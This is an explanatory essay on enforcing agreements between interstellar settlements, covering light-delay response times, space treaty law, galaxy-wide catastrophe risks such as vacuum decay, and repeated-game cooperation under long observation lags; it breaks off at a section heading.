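# Enforcing agreements across interstellar distances, and whether enforcers can be limited to enforcement

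## How distance and delay weaken enforcement

Interstellar enforcement is the problem of making agreements hold between communities around different stars. No such communities exist yet. Writers on space governance discuss the problem because nothing can travel faster than light, so a government or court in one star system would learn of a broken agreement in another only years later and would need more years to respond. Enforcement here means making a rule hold, either by preventing violations or by penalizing violators. A settlement is an inhabited star system, or a smaller colony, with its own industry and government.

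Suppose that a group of people in the solar system hold title to an uninhabited star, under an agreement that every settlement has signed. Such a title would need new law, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating any part of space (Haqq-Misra 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*). One of the signatories is a settlement near that star and ten light-years from the Sun. In year 0 its machines reach the star and begin to surround it with solar collectors. If the star is like the Sun, the settlement has taken a power supply of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some forty trillion times the roughly 10¹³ watts that humanity now generates (Wright, Mullan and colleagues 2014, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*).

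### Detecting, attributing, deciding, acting

To enforce the agreement, the owners have to detect the seizure, identify who did it, decide on a response and carry it out. Delay hinders each step in a different way.

The owners cannot detect the work before year 10, when light from the first collectors reaches the solar system. Whether they notice anything then depends on how far the work has gone. Collectors around a star give off the energy they capture as infrared heat, and Wright and colleagues cite calculations from 1966 and 1979 that the instruments of the time could have detected a complete shell of collectors several hundred parsecs away (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). A finished shell would be conspicuous at ten light-years, but the first factory on a moon in that system, which the owners would most want to detect, probably would not be.

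Attribution means establishing who broke the agreement and whether they had an excuse. Infrared light does not identify who was responsible. The settlement's government might blame a breakaway faction, a faulty probe or some third party, and it might be telling the truth. Investigators on Earth can put hundreds of questions to a suspect and compare the replies, but here each question and answer would take twenty years, allowing perhaps three exchanges in a human lifetime. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* suggests that distant legal orders would come to treat telemetry, the automatic stream of readings from machines, as testimony. The essay also raises a concern about who would hear appeals when the telemetry is incomplete, corrupted or late.

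A single authority in the solar system could decide about as fast as governments do now, though its information would be ten years old. An alliance of settlements would be slower, because if its members live ten light-years from whoever chairs it, a call for votes takes twenty years to go out and come back. The members may also not want to enforce the agreement. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, argues that when whole galaxies are involved, punishing an aggressor is difficult and takes a lot of resources, and each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and stay out of the conflict.

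An enforcement fleet that leaves in year 10 carries orders based on conditions in year 0, and its commanders cannot usefully consult anyone on the way. *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* (2023), a study of signalling between moving spacecraft and their ports, concludes that crews must accept "highly autonomous operations" for nearly all of a mission, largely regardless of their speed. Whoever commands the fleet on arrival decides whether the offence is still going on and whether the people now in charge had any part in it.

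### Signal times and the response time

Light takes a little over a second to reach the Moon and, according to The Space Review, roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013) puts the round trip for a signal to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, at 8.5 years. For light to cross the Milky Way, the blog essay *Distributed Galactic Governance* (2025) uses the common round figure of 100,000 years. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, which Forethought rounds down to a lag of 2 million years.

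| Distance | One-way signal | Earliest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 200,000 years |
| Earth to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

What matters to a violator is the response time, the time from the violation to the arrival of its consequences. If d is the distance, c the speed of light and v the average speed of the force that the enforcers send, then

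T = d/c + decision time + d/v

The first term is the time the news takes to arrive, and the last is the time the force takes to travel. For the seized star, if the force flies at half the speed of light and the decision takes no time, T = 10 + 20 = 30 years. The crew would age only about 17 years on the way, because moving clocks run slow, but the settlement would still have had the full 30 years to use the star.

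Better engines have a limited effect on T, which falls to about 21 years at nine-tenths of the speed of light and cannot go below 2d/c, or 20 years. Slower ships make T much longer. At a tenth of the speed of light, it is 110 years. Wright and colleagues estimate that today's interplanetary probes travel at around a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the flight alone would take 100,000 years.

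The decision time also grows with distance, although it is a separate term in the formula. If the owners ask the settlement one question before they launch, they add 2d/c, and the thirty years become fifty.

A further disadvantage is that the violator can see the force leave. Light from a launch in year 10 reaches the settlement in year 20, and the ships arrive in year 30, so the defenders have ten years to prepare, using a star's whole output. In general, ships that travel a distance d at speed v give d/v − d/c of warning. The owners can shorten the warning by flying faster, but at launch they also have to guess how strong the settlement will be when the ships arrive, thirty years after the latest events they have seen there.

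The same arithmetic limits the size of any state that relies on sending orders and troops. Wright and colleagues argue that the distances between stars rule out coordination and coercion, and put the reach of an "interstellar Napoleon" at one light-lifetime, the distance light travels during his life. A ruler who wanted to hear that an order had been obeyed could reach only half as far, because the report would have to travel back. Signal delay matters much less for Mars. It would disrupt a conversation, but it would add little to a response time made up mostly of deliberation and months of flight, and governments on Earth have dealt with delays of months before.

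One remedy is to station the force closer to where it may be needed. *Xenology*, a long survey of speculation about extraterrestrial societies, imagines a galactic government that posts warships and supply depots near populated centres and directs them by message. Suppose a depot is one light-year from the seized star. News takes ten years to reach the solar system, the order takes ten years to come back, and the ships need two years at half light speed. The total is 22 years, which is an improvement but still above the floor of 20. The response becomes much faster only if the depot's commander may decide without asking. News then reaches the depot in one year, the ships arrive two years later, and T is three years. If the enforcer is inside the settlement, the only delay is the time needed to decide.

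That is the reasoning behind Forethought's statement that "swift justice must be local", which seems correct as far as the physics goes. But delegating enforcement to a local commander speeds up only the response to a settlement's offences. A commander who may act without asking may also act wrongly, and the people who appointed the commander would still need the same thirty years to find out and send someone to put it right.

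### Punishment, prevention and monitoring

Everything so far concerns punishment after a violation has been detected. Punishment can undo the wrong by taking the star back, or deter it if the settlement's leaders expect the fleet and care about what happens in year 30. Both become less reliable the longer the response takes, because the leaders who ordered the seizure may be dead by then and the energy the settlement has already spent can't be recovered.

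Preventing a violation means stopping it before it is complete, so enforcers must be able to respond in less time than the violation takes. Seizing and enclosing a star might take many decades, so even a distant enforcer could arrive before the end. Launching a probe takes far less time. So, perhaps, would setting off one of the disasters, discussed later, that could start in one settlement and destroy all the others, leaving nobody to punish or to be punished. For quick violations, the enforcer must already be on the spot, or someone must have taken away the means beforehand.

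It is easy to confuse enforcement with monitoring and verification. Monitoring is observing conduct to detect violations, as a telescope in the solar system does when it records the star's infrared output. Verification is giving other parties good grounds to believe that a rule is being kept, or that a monitor works as agreed. The telescope's operators might see nothing wrong for a century and still be unable to convince a suspicious third settlement, which would have to trust both the instrument and the people reading it. Even a perfectly monitored and verified violation may go unpunished if nobody has a force to send.

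### How states enforce treaties without a world government

States on Earth have no world government above them, yet they sign treaties and mostly keep them. *Celestial Anarchy*, an economics paper on property in outer space, goes further and argues that private parties can enforce property rights without any government, as they have done on Earth. The paper addresses the legal gap that Article II leaves for space commerce. Even if its argument succeeds there, slow news is a separate difficulty, because the usual substitutes for a sovereign depend on fairly quick news.

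The simplest of these is reciprocity, in which each state keeps its side of a bargain because the other can stop keeping its own if it doesn't. A state cheated by a neighbour on Earth can retaliate within days, but one cheated from ten light-years away goes on honouring the agreement for ten years before it learns that the other has stopped.

Sanctions work by withholding something the violator needs. The Space Review gives the example of the G7's price cap on Russian seaborne oil, which the governments enforced by controlling access to shipping, finance and insurance. A settlement with its own star and its own industry may need very little from anyone. It might still want information, and an embargo on information travels at the speed of light, so the penalty for seizing the star could arrive in year 20 instead of year 30. However, a settlement that has just acquired a second star might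 not care about losing that information.

States also use inspection, which space law already provides for. Haqq-Misra notes that Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to open their installations on other celestial bodies to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. No case has yet tested these conditions. The article refers to visits, and Haqq-Misra doubts that states could feasibly send a representative to inspect equipment around another star. Even if an inspector left for the settlement at half light speed on the day the notice was sent, the notice would arrive after ten years and the inspector after twenty, and the report would reach home after thirty. The hosts would have ten years between the notice and the inspection to hide any violations.

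Other parts of the treaty would still formally apply. Article VI makes states responsible for the conduct of their private companies in space and requires "continuing supervision" of them. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the craft and the people aboard wherever they go. Read literally, these articles might give a government on Earth legal authority over the machines that seized the star. Haqq-Misra thinks it is unclear what continuing supervision requires on long missions, and doubts that continuous monitoring would be practical even for a settlement on Mars. The Space Review argues that a statute's force depends on the channel that communicates it and the power that can enforce it, so jurisdiction weakens with distance. On this view, legal drafting alone cannot close the gap between legal authority and actual enforcement.

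### How the question arose

*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), directed by Robert Wise, introduced a wide public to the idea of an irresistible police force confined to a single task. In the film, an alien visitor named Klaatu tells an audience of scientists that an interplanetary organisation has created a force of invincible robots. "In matters of aggression," he explains, "we have given them absolute power over us." Earth may join the arrangement or face obliteration. The film does not explain how the planets ensured that the robots would use their power only in matters of aggression.

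*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), offers a more general concept. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be a government in the usual sense. Bostrom allows for a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that its subjects would hardly notice, because it acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. He also allows for a moral code that needs no central office because its followers enforce it by favouring one another. Singletons can coexist if they are too far apart to affect each other, but a world government on Earth would not count as one if independent colonies lay within its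 reach. Settlements ten light-years apart don't fit either case well, because they are near enough to harm each other but too far apart for one to govern the other from day to day.

For some years, writers raised questions about this without answering them. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), a paper on what starships might do for human thought, lists among the open problems of political philosophy whether interstellar political institutions are possible even in principle and, if not, whether interstellar anarchy is inevitable.

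Concrete proposals appeared in 2025 and 2026, mostly in essays and forum posts. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, June 2025) argued that without a very widespread and effective system of governance, some settlement would almost inevitably start a galaxy-wide catastrophe. The same writer compared possible remedies in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (February 2026). Eric Neyman's essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposed a superintelligence limited to keeping the peace on Earth, which would also block premature claims to space. He mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering nearly the same idea in 2022. In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* as a recommended scenario, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its main proposal, to delay superintelligence until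 2040. A supplement on space governance suggested in passing that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought developed this suggestion into a full proposal on 26 August 2026.

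## What a distant violation could do, and how reliable enforcement must be

How reliable enforcement must be depends on what it has to prevent. Seizing a star harms its owners but leaves everyone else mostly unaffected, so a system that stopped 99 out of 100 seizures would be worth having. Proponents of interstellar enforcement also want to prevent worse harms, a few of which would be irreversible even if they happened only once.

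### Racing for unclaimed stars

If nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, whoever lands first gets it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used an economic model to work out how settlers would then behave. In the model, a colony builds up resources R, uses a fixed amount F to build a launching facility, and uses the rest to build and launch N = (R − F)/C probes, where C is the amount each probe takes. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many probes on the way. If a colony must launch A probes for one to survive the trip, it founds G = N/A new colonies on average.

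Suppose G is ten at the frontier. Colonists there could launch earlier, or build fewer but faster probes, and still leave a successor. Those who did would claim the next stars before more patient colonists arrived. The same competition would then repeat among the new leaders until G fell to one and nobody had a surplus left to trade for speed. A colony that launched a thousand probes would then lose 999 of them on average. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony may act on its own values, and that the process runs long enough for selection to take over. He also expects stragglers to hurry after the leaders and avoid slow projects, leaving large amounts of resources unused behind the frontier.

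The result depends on many generations of fairly short hops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that long-range settlement would take few generations and limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Hanson pointed out in a March 1998 mailing-list reply that any effective property rights would slow colonisation, and that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

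### Suffering and galaxy-wide catastrophes

A settlement might also create suffering on an enormous scale, for example by running vast numbers of digital minds in misery. Writers on the long-term future call this danger an s-risk. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, rejects his Hobbesian picture of space colonies as largely flawed, but accepts that any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space should include suffering risks.

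Some disasters could start in one settlement and destroy all the others. Jordan Stone listed ten kinds in a June 2025 post. He left out supernovae, asteroid impacts and nuclear war because a civilisation spread over many stars would survive them. For each kind, he guessed how likely it is to be possible, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it.

| Catastrophe | Possible? | Would it end a galactic civilisation? |
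|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
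| Conflict with alien intelligence | 75% | 90% |

Stone presents these figures as personal guesses. In most of the speculative physics rows, he uses 10% as a placeholder for great uncertainty and says that a conservative figure would be closer to 1%. The societal collapse row doesn't fit his definition well. Lukas Finnveden, who works on risks from advanced AI, commented that the category is very broad and that most kinds of collapse would not spread from one settlement to all the rest.

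Stone has also become less sure of the overall threat. If the ten rows are independent, his figures imply a more than 99% chance that at least one of these catastrophes is both possible and deadly. In his February 2026 follow-up, he put the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

### Vacuum decay

In physics, a vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If a deeper valley lies farther out, our vacuum is a "false" one and could drop into the lower state.

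The drop would start with a bubble. Converting space to the new state releases energy that grows with the bubble's volume, while forming the wall takes energy that grows with its surface area. Small bubbles therefore collapse, and large enough ones keep growing. According to *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 review of the physics, the energy released would drive the wall to nearly the speed of light, and the laws of physics inside would be radically different. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside the bubble.

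A distant enforcer could not punish this violation. The bubble would arrive at almost the same time as the news of it, so the enforcer would learn of the offence at about the moment of being destroyed, with the offender long dead. A threat of punishment would not deter somebody who had already accepted that outcome, or prevent an accident.

Whether anyone could start such a bubble is uncertain. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) identified 105 suitable physicists and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is a false one. They also estimated the chance that, if it is, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven answered 0% and five answered 90% or more. The paper gives the average as 18.8%, which doesn't fit those counts, because five answers of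 90% or more out of twenty would make the average at least 22.5%.

Several of those who answered 0% argued that the vacuum has already been tested, since it survived the extremely hot and dense early universe. At the other extreme, respondents argued that a sufficiently motivated civilisation could eventually do anything that physics permits. *Destroying the universe* takes an intermediate position, putting the chance that we live in a false vacuum at about 90% and the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at around 25%. One route would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but nobody knows how to produce the exact arrangement of a great many Higgs bosons that it requires within a minute region. Natural cosmic-ray collisions show that ordinary particle colliders are safe, but they provide almost no evidence about engineered collisions of many particles at once.

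Finnveden noted that Stone's 50% estimate for vacuum decay matched the survey's answer about whether decay is possible in principle, but that the survey's figure for inducing it was much lower. Stone replied that one respondent had convinced him that arbitrarily advanced technology could induce anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave a counterexample, a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. That seems a good reply. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives a roughly one in ten chance that someone could set off vacuum decay, well below Stone's estimate.

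The size of the machine needed to trigger vacuum decay also matters. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, which proposes an interstellar treaty against a related disaster, estimates that a collider built with existing technology would have to be 10,000 light-years long to reach the Planck energy, the scale at which gravity needs a quantum description. Laser-driven accelerators might be far shorter. If vacuum decay required the larger machine, few actors could build it and others would have a long time to notice. If the machine could fit inside one star system, every settlement would be a possible source of vacuum decay.

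Running away would save some people at best. A commenter on Stone's post suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions would soon be beyond each other's reach. Another pointed out that two probes, each moving at 0.7 of the speed of light, have a relative speed of only 0.94 of it, so an effect travelling at light speed can still get from one to the other. The expansion of the universe does eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach. *Destroying the universe* models a civilisation that spreads at light speed while settlers in some galaxies trigger decay as soon as they arrive, and finds that the survivors are those near the outer frontier. If the expected number of triggers, N, is large, the model's geometry implies that about 12/N of the galaxies survive, or roughly 1% if N is a thousand. If settlers are slow enough relative to the bubbles, almost no galaxies survive.

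### Hostile self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe reaches a star system, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The hostile version, which Stone takes from the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, also destroys any civilisation it finds. If each probe made two successful copies, 37 generations would produce more than 100 billion probes, about one for every star in the galaxy.

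Punishing the people who launched the first probe would not stop its copies. By the time a fleet arrived, copies might have left for several more systems, and they would get further ahead while the fleet stayed to punish the launchers. The launchers may also have expected to die, because a machine that kills every civilisation it meets could kill theirs too.

Unlike vacuum decay, these probes can be fought. They travel slower than light, so a settlement that noticed the launch would have some warning, as it would with an enforcement fleet. Finnveden thought an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy such machines before they became strong enough to threaten it. Stone largely agrees in a follow-up, except about probes released into uninhabited space, where they could multiply before anybody met them.

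### Ord's model and the required reliability

Settling more planets protects a civilisation against local disasters, because survivors elsewhere can rebuild. It also creates more places from which a shared disaster could start. In a comment on Stone's post, the philosopher Toby Ord put both effects into a simple model. Each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. People from surviving planets resettle the lost ones, so local disasters end the civilisation only if they strike every planet in the same century. With n planets, the risk per century is approximately

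0.1ⁿ + n × 10⁻⁶

while n is small. For large n, the second term becomes 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Planets | All fail locally | One destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | about 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0104% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 0.00071% |
| 100 | negligible | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | negligible | 63% | 63% |

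The total risk is lowest at six planets. Each additional planet divides the local risk by ten but adds one in a million to the shared risk, and after the sixth the increase is larger than the reduction. A hundred planets are about as dangerous as four, and a civilisation with a million would probably not last the century. Ord called the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary. If each planet added only one in a trillion to the shared risk, the best number would be twelve, and if it added none, more planets would always be safer.

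The same arithmetic gives a requirement for a settled galaxy. To hold the total risk to 1% per century across 100 billion independent star systems, each system may contribute at most

0.01 / 10¹¹ = 10⁻¹³

or one chance in ten trillion per century. Ord thought that a single civilisation might get its risk down to 1% per century without great difficulty, but was less sure that 10⁻¹³ was possible.

For an enforcer, the figure has to cover both how often settlements would start a catastrophe and how often enforcement would fail to stop one. Suppose that, in any century, one settlement in a million would start a catastrophe if left alone. That makes 100,000 attempts across the galaxy, and enforcers could miss at most one in ten million. Any catastrophes that enforcers caused would count against the same allowance.

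Nobody could confirm this reliability by testing it in advance. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹³ per system per century, people would need to observe about thirty trillion system-centuries without a failure, which would take 30,000 years with 100 billion systems. Ord adds that only the actual probability of failure has to be this low. People could reasonably go ahead while being much less than 99.999999999% confident that they had achieved it.

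Even at a risk of 1% per century, a civilisation has only a 50% chance of lasting 69 centuries. Stone concluded that any constant risk, however small, becomes a near-certainty given enough time. A civilisation could survive indefinitely if the risk instead kept falling by a fixed fraction each century, which is Ord's condition. For example, a risk that began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century would add up to about 10% over all future time.

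### Do settlements fail independently?

The multiplication treats each settlement's risk as independent, but physics is the same everywhere. If physics prevents one settlement from triggering vacuum decay, it prevents a hundred billion from doing so. If the chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at all is one in ten, as the survey's averages suggest, the total risk from it stays below about 10% however many systems people settle. One commenter compared the situation to flipping a coin that may have heads on both sides. Each safe century is like another flip that lands heads, and makes it more likely that vacuum decay can't be triggered.

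This is a reason to be less pessimistic overall, but it does little to relax the requirement on enforcers, because they are needed only if the catastrophe is possible, and in that case the full requirement applies. Stone replied that a galactic civilisation would have to know whether its coin always lands heads or does so 99.9999999% of the time, and he was not sure how it could find out.

Settlements might also make the same decisions. If copies of one AI system governed all of them, they would probably either all refrain from dangerous experiments or all carry them out. If a thousand independent designs were spread over the galaxy, each could be allowed a 10⁻⁵ chance per century of choosing catastrophe, a much less demanding requirement than 10⁻¹³. In his follow-up, Stone calls a lack of divergence one of the strongest reasons to doubt that these risks are a threat.

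Another commenter feared that uniformity would threaten liberalism and the variety of ways to flourish, though, and a flaw in the common design would appear everywhere at once. Uniformity also wouldn't eliminate accidents, since Ord's point was that each settlement would add its own accident risk even if all of them were well-intentioned and fully coordinated. That part of the calculation still holds despite the objection, unless most settlements lack the means to cause such an accident.

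### Would attackers or defenders have the advantage?

Technology is defence-dominant when holding territory is easier than taking or destroying it. In 2025 Stone expected attackers to have the advantage between star systems in the long run. He argued that countries took thousands of years to create, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He could not imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to overcome them.

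Finnveden thought defence more likely to win, though he was not very confident and said only that he put the chance of offence-dominance below 50%. To destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy in a very small space, with a narrow laser beam or a fast projectile, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Delay helps the defender. A gunner ten light-years away sees where a habitat was ten years ago, and the beam needs another ten years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those twenty years, it will be some 630,000 kilometres from the expected spot. A planet could not dodge so easily. Stone has since moved towards Finnveden's view, and wrote in the follow-up that fundamental physics favours defence, though it is hard to say by how much.

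If they are right, hostile probes and interstellar wars become less of a threat to a settled galaxy. A bubble of vacuum decay remains just as dangerous because no defence stops it, and Finnveden made an exception for it. Other harms become harder to correct. For example, a thief who has fortified a stolen star can keep it, which strengthens the incentive to arrive first. Hanson's racing model already assumes that the first probe to land at a star gets it.

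Defence dominance does not protect people from the government of their own settlement. Suppose a government ten light-years away keeps billions of minds in misery and its neighbours find out. The defences that would stop an invasion would also stop a rescue, and weapons strong enough to break through might kill the people the neighbours wanted to save. One commenter on Stone's post imagined the neighbours launching ships for a just war and then finding that they could do nothing. Outside help would have to arrive before the settlement built its defences, or be there already. Stone also thinks that the most likely motive for deliberately starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe is a wish to end such suffering, so cruelty in one unreachable settlement could endanger all the others.

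## Reciprocity and reputation when news travels slowly

Neighbours who can't invade a fortified settlement can still stop dealing with it. Reciprocity relies on this threat, which works if cheats lose more when the relationship ends than they gain before it ends. Slow news weakens the threat because cheats can keep gaining until their neighbours find out.

### Why repeated dealing sustains cooperation

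Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2020) uses a version in which Alice and Bob get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect.

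Game theory textbooks put the players of a simultaneous game in separate rooms so that neither can react to the other. Fourny points out that distance has the same effect. If Alice on Earth and Bob on Mars each decide before light from the other's decision could arrive, their moves count as simultaneous. If they were ten light-years apart, Alice's choice would count as simultaneous with anything Bob did in the ten years before or after it.

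When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. Under a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to a defector. More generally, a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, since endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

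### How long a lag can cooperation survive?

Suppose a settlement receives c a year while both sides cooperate, t a year while it cheats an unsuspecting partner, and p a year after the partner has stopped cooperating, where t > c > p. It discounts future payoffs at a rate r a year, and its punishment begins L years after it starts to cheat. Cooperating forever is worth c/r. Cheating is worth

(t/r)(1 − e^(−rL)) + (p/r)e^(−rL)

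because the settlement gets t for L years and p from then on. Cheating doesn't pay if this is no greater than c/r, which requires e^(−rL) to be at least (t − c)/(t − p). Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ (1/r) ln((t − p)/(t − c))

With t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1, the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69, so at a discount rate of 1% a year the lag must be under about 69 years.

Whether L is a one-way delay or a round trip depends on where the cheater's loss occurs. Suppose Alice's settlement receives a stream of research results from Bob's, d light-years away. News of her cheating takes d years to reach Bob, and the results he has already sent keep arriving for another d years, so the lag is 2d. If he was sending goods by ship, the lag is longer. But if Alice values something that happens where Bob is, such as his leaving a planet untouched, she loses it as soon as he finds out, and the lag is d.

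| Discount rate per year | Farthest partner, one-way lag | Farthest partner, round-trip lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 light-years | 35 light-years |
| 0.1% | 690 light-years | 350 light-years |
| 0.01% | 6,900 light-years | 3,500 light-years |
| 0.000028% | 2.5 million light-years | 1.2 million light-years |

For Andromeda, in the last row, r must be below about 3 in 10 million a year for a one-way lag and below about half that for a round trip.

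Such a low rate requires more than patience. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder 2009) notes that a discount factor can also represent the probability that the players will meet again. Anything that might end the relationship therefore adds to r, including the destruction of a settlement or a successor government that no longer wants the deal. A perfectly patient civilisation facing Ord's 1% risk of destruction per century would have an r of about 0.01% a year. With the payoffs above, it could sustain cooperation over a lag of about 6,900 years, far too short for a signal to cross the Milky Way. For r to be as low as 3 in 10 million, the parties would have to expect their relationship to last more than three million years.

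Better payoffs can't make up for a high discount rate, because they enter the formula only through a logarithm. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a trade with Andromeda would need (t − p)/(t − c) to be about e^25,000. A deal can easily fail, though, if the payoffs get worse. If a settlement is nearly self-sufficient and gets 2.9 without its partner instead of 1, the longest lag at which cooperation can hold at 1% falls from 69 years to less than five. According to a commentary in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), civilisations probably wouldn't gain much from cooperating over very large distances, because communication would be so slow. If so, they would also have little to lose by cheating.

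The formula also assumes that cheating doesn't make the cheater stronger and that both sides survive to continue the game. A settlement that seizes a star may no longer need its partners, and one that sets off vacuum decay leaves no partners to retaliate. So even with short lags, reciprocity is suited to trade and mutual restraint but not to preventing galaxy-wide catastrophes.

### The trade between Earth and Andromeda

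Forethought illustrates the difficulty with what it calls a moral trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to run hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Each cares about what happens in the other's galaxy, so neither has to ship anything.

If Andy cheats by running hedonium on his own computers as well, Earl may never find out, because from space a computer running hedonium probably looks about the same as one running copies of Earl. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a study of deterrence between civilisations, states more generally that a civilisation can do little to check another's statements without a physical visit.

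Suppose that the chance of Earl ever finding out is q. The condition then becomes

q e^(−rL) ≥ (t − c)/(t − p)

With the payoffs used above, the right-hand side is one half. If Andy has less than a 50% chance of being caught, he does better by cheating, no matter how patient he is or how short the lag is.

Even if Andy's cheating is reliably detected, Earl runs hedonium for the 2 million years (Forethought's rounded figure) before the news arrives, and he can't take any of it back. Only the one-way delay matters, because Andy cares about the hedonium on Earth and loses it when Earl stops. Andy would still need a discount rate below about 3 in 10 million a year to prefer honesty.

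Ambiguous evidence lengthens the lag L, because Earl needs time to collect more of it before he retaliates. If he retaliated at the first suspicious reading, he would sooner or later punish an honest partner. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who retaliate only after a statistical test finds sufficient evidence of cheating, and shows that a folk theorem still holds if the players can control both false alarms and missed violations. For Andromeda, collecting the evidence would probably take much less time than light takes to travel.

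### What the folk theorem with lags proves

*Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) proves that players can sustain cooperation even if they learn about one another's actions late, which may seem to conflict with these numbers. Its simplest result assumes that all players receive their information about each period within some fixed number of periods, K. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any payoffs that they could sustain without lags.

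The proof splits the game into K + 1 interleaved games, or "threads". If K is ten and each period is a year, the first thread consists of years 0, 11, 22 and so on, and the second of years 1, 12, 23 and so on. Players respond only to earlier moves in the same thread. By year 11 everybody has seen what happened in year 0, so there is no lag within a thread, and if a player cheats in year 0, the others start punishing them in year 11.

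The drawback is that eleven years pass between turns of a thread. If a unit of payoff next year is worth δ today, a unit at the thread's next turn is worth δ¹¹. With t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1, a trigger strategy needs a discount factor of at least one half between turns, so δ must be at least (1/2)^(1/11), or about 0.94. This means a discount rate of at most about 6% a year. If K is 2.5 million, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 3 in 10 million a year.

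So the theorem and the lag formula agree. The theorem holds for any fixed lag, provided the players are patient enough that the delay makes almost no difference to them. It doesn't guarantee cooperation between players whose patience is limited. In the lag formula, rL has to stay below 0.69 for these payoffs, so a civilisation that spread ten times as far would need a discount rate ten times lower. Fudenberg and colleagues expect their results to hold if longer lags become somewhat more likely as players become more patient, but they don't know how fast the lags could grow.

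The paper also proves results for lags with no upper limit, under stronger assumptions. With two players, reports must almost always be correct when they arrive, and only a small fraction may never arrive. With more players, the proof relies on players exchanging messages about what they have seen. A player who has seen nothing must be able to assume that someone else probably has seen something. In the main version these messages arrive instantly, which is impossible between stars, but the paper shows that the result also holds if message delays have a known maximum. In every version, each report carries a timestamp, and the players face the same choices in every period.

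Light delay satisfies these assumptions fairly well, because a fixed distance gives a known maximum lag. Evidence that never arrives is a bigger problem. If nobody can tell from outside what Andy's computers are running, Earl never learns of most of his cheating, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Shared reputation

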